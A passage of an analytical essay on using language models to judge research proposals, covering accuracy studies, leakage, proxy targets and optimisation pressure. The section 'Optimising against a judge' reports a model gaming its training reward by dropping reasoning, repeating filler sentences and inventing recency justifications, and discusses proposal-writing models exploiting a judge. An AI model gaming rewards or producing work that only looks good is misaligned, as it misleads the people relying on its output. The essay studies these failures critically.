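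Another concern is that a model could do well without understanding either idea. Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so the model could just pick the idea the paper is promoting. Wen and colleagues partly tested for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts. Accuracy averaged 81 percent on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5 percent where it gave the wrong one, so the system probably uses some of them but doesn't depend on any one. They say they can't rule out other shortcuts.

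A follow-up study shows how narrow this skill can be. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards for language tasks. It picked the more successful idea in 77.1 percent of new pairs from those leaderboards, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. On leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7 percent, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0. The best of their other trained versions reached 49.1 percent on these fields. The training and test ideas in the first comparison came from the same leaderboards and the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method tend to win on each. A funder assessing a new line of safety research has no such leaderboard on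 which to train a model.

### Matching human verdicts

Another approach is to compare models with expert judges. One experimenter gave GPT-4 the 500-word summaries of entries to the AI Alignment Awards and asked it to find the winners. The experimenter improved the instructions until GPT-4 identified the winner of the goal misgeneralisation contest in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instructions, it did not find the winner of the shutdown contest in any of 10 runs. When GPT-4 instead compared two entries at a time in a knockout tournament, it found the shutdown winner in 5 of 10 runs and the goal misgeneralisation winner in none.

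There were only two winners to find, however many times the test was run. The first result illustrates how repeated adjustment can fit instructions to one answer without improving the judge. The second may reflect how far the shutdown winner stood out, as one judge remembered it. GPT-4 was more consistent at spotting entries the judges had given zero, though it usually rejected one or two slightly better ones too.

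A more recent comparison used papers from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and social science. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave GPT-5 Pro 45 of these papers and the same instructions that the human evaluators had received. These are the rank correlations for the overall rating and four of the six more specific criteria:

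| Criterion | Two human evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The second column has an advantage because an average is less noisy than one person's rating. After correcting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues put the model's overall figure at 0.44, almost the same as a second human's. They conclude that GPT-5 Pro is about as useful as one more expert rater.

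That conclusion depends on using rank correlations. The ordinary correlation was 0.57 between two humans, but only 0.34 between the model and the human average. One reason is that GPT-5 Pro gave moderate ratings to papers that humans thought were excellent or terrible. Its average rating was also higher, at 81 out of 100 compared with 74 for the humans, and on some papers it missed important criticisms that the experts had made. A funder looking for a few outstanding proposals would care most about the top of the scale, where the model's ratings are least informative.

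### What the models have already seen

GPT-5.4 is newer than every paper in Tong and colleagues' main test and may have been trained on later work citing them, so its 81.6 percent could partly reflect memory rather than prediction. Their results for 2025 papers are more convincing. The trained judge did just as well on these, and the improvement from training remained when the researchers kept only papers that came out after the original models did. They don't report GPT-5.4's score on the 2025 papers, which would allow the fairest comparison with the trained judge.

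The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, so GPT-5 Pro's training data could have included some of them too. The researchers instructed the model to ignore any prior information about a paper's authors or publication history, but nobody can check whether it did. They suggest testing models on papers that enter the evaluation process after training has ended.

Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's training data, and their search tool could find only older papers. They also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished projects from the execution study by Si and colleagues, and it judged 63.6 percent correctly. This is the cleanest test of the system, but with so few pairs the 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 78 percent. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so always picking the existing method would have done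 equally well if the new ideas lost in 21 of the 33 pairs.

Even here, the descriptions could have leaked some information about the results. The language models that wrote them were told to leave the results out, but they worked from papers that included them, so they could have described successful methods more confidently or in more detail than failed ones. Collecting the descriptions before anyone runs the experiments would remove this problem.

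*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for leakage by asking models to predict paper awards from before and after a cut-off date, using only a frozen collection of evidence. If the models remembered the older awards, they should have done better on those, but seven of the 11 did better on the newer ones. This doesn't mean that leakage is rare, because the models did badly on both. The best score on the newer papers was 34 percent, with four possible answers to choose from. Across the whole benchmark, over a quarter of the runs that the researchers examined ended before the model had finished, so low scores are hard to interpret.

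### From one target to another

Suppose a judge passes all these checks and its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with citations. If citations have a correlation of 0.3 with real importance, the judge's correlation with importance can be anywhere in the range

0.6 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.3²)),

or from −0.58 to 0.94. If the judge knows nothing about importance except what helps it to predict citations, the figure is 0.18. A judge with a good record on citations could therefore be excellent, nearly useless or actively harmful for choosing safety research, and its record on citations can't show which.

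Training a judge on one field or measure can improve its predictions on others. When Tong and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter judge only on computer science, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4 to 70.9 percent. The version trained on citations from all fields also improved at predicting review scores and online attention. But citations, review scores and online attention all measure how well other people receive a paper. A judge could predict them by learning what is fashionable and well presented, so an unfashionable safety project would be a much harder test.

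Bowkis and colleagues give an example closer to safety. Developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn enough about how models behave to design better ones. This could work, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn their flaws too, and the developers would notice only if they could recognise a good honesty test. Among other solutions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Researchers could test which methods help non-experts reach the right answer, then use the best ones on questions that nobody can yet answer.

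### Optimising against a judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary proposals can still fail when it picks the best from a large pool. Suppose its scores are normally distributed, and 1 percent of proposals contain a flaw that makes them worthless but raises their score by four standard deviations. If the judge picks the best of ten proposals, the winner has the flaw about 10 percent of the time. If it picks the best of 1,000, the winner almost certainly has the flaw. The judge is just as accurate on the average proposal, but a larger pool is more likely to include a flawed one, which will usually get the highest score.

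Training a model to satisfy the judge makes this more likely, because the model can learn to produce the flaw. Mule and colleagues saw a simple example of this when they rewarded a model for correct predictions and for presenting its reasoning in a set format. Partway through training, one version of the model stopped giving reasoning but still received the reward for format. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences instead. Another version justified its choices by saying an idea was more recent, even when it had no information about dates.

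Tong and colleagues used a judge model trained on citations to teach a second model to propose research. The second model wrote several follow-up ideas for each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. A smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, three other language models decided by majority vote whether the second model's new ideas had more potential than those it wrote before training. The new ideas won 81.5 percent of the time, and 83 percent when the starting papers came from later in the year.

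The researchers also repeated the process with a judge that had no citation training. The resulting ideas won 73 and 70.5 percent of the time, so well over half of the improvement came from training the model with any language model as the judge. Citation training added something, but no person rated the ideas or carried them out. The judge and the three voting models may simply favor the same kind of writing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing some of the ideas in experiments.

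There is some evidence that newer models write proposals that look better than they are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish in 2026. The models often chose similar tasks and methods, but rarely the specific approaches that people pursued. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected chance of success. Proposals unlike anything that people had published did worst, which is evidence against the idea that the models were finding opportunities everyone else had missed. However, these ratings are also early judgments, and experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, as grant reviewers seem to.

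A funder who uses a model judge could fund a small random sample of proposals regardless of score and keep the results out of the judge's training. If the scores stop predicting those results as the models writing the proposals improve, those models have probably learned to exploit the judge. This test would work best for proposals that lead to a clear experimental result within weeks. For research whose value depends on systems that don't exist yet, the test would have the same problem as the judge, because nobody could yet tell which finished projects had succeeded.
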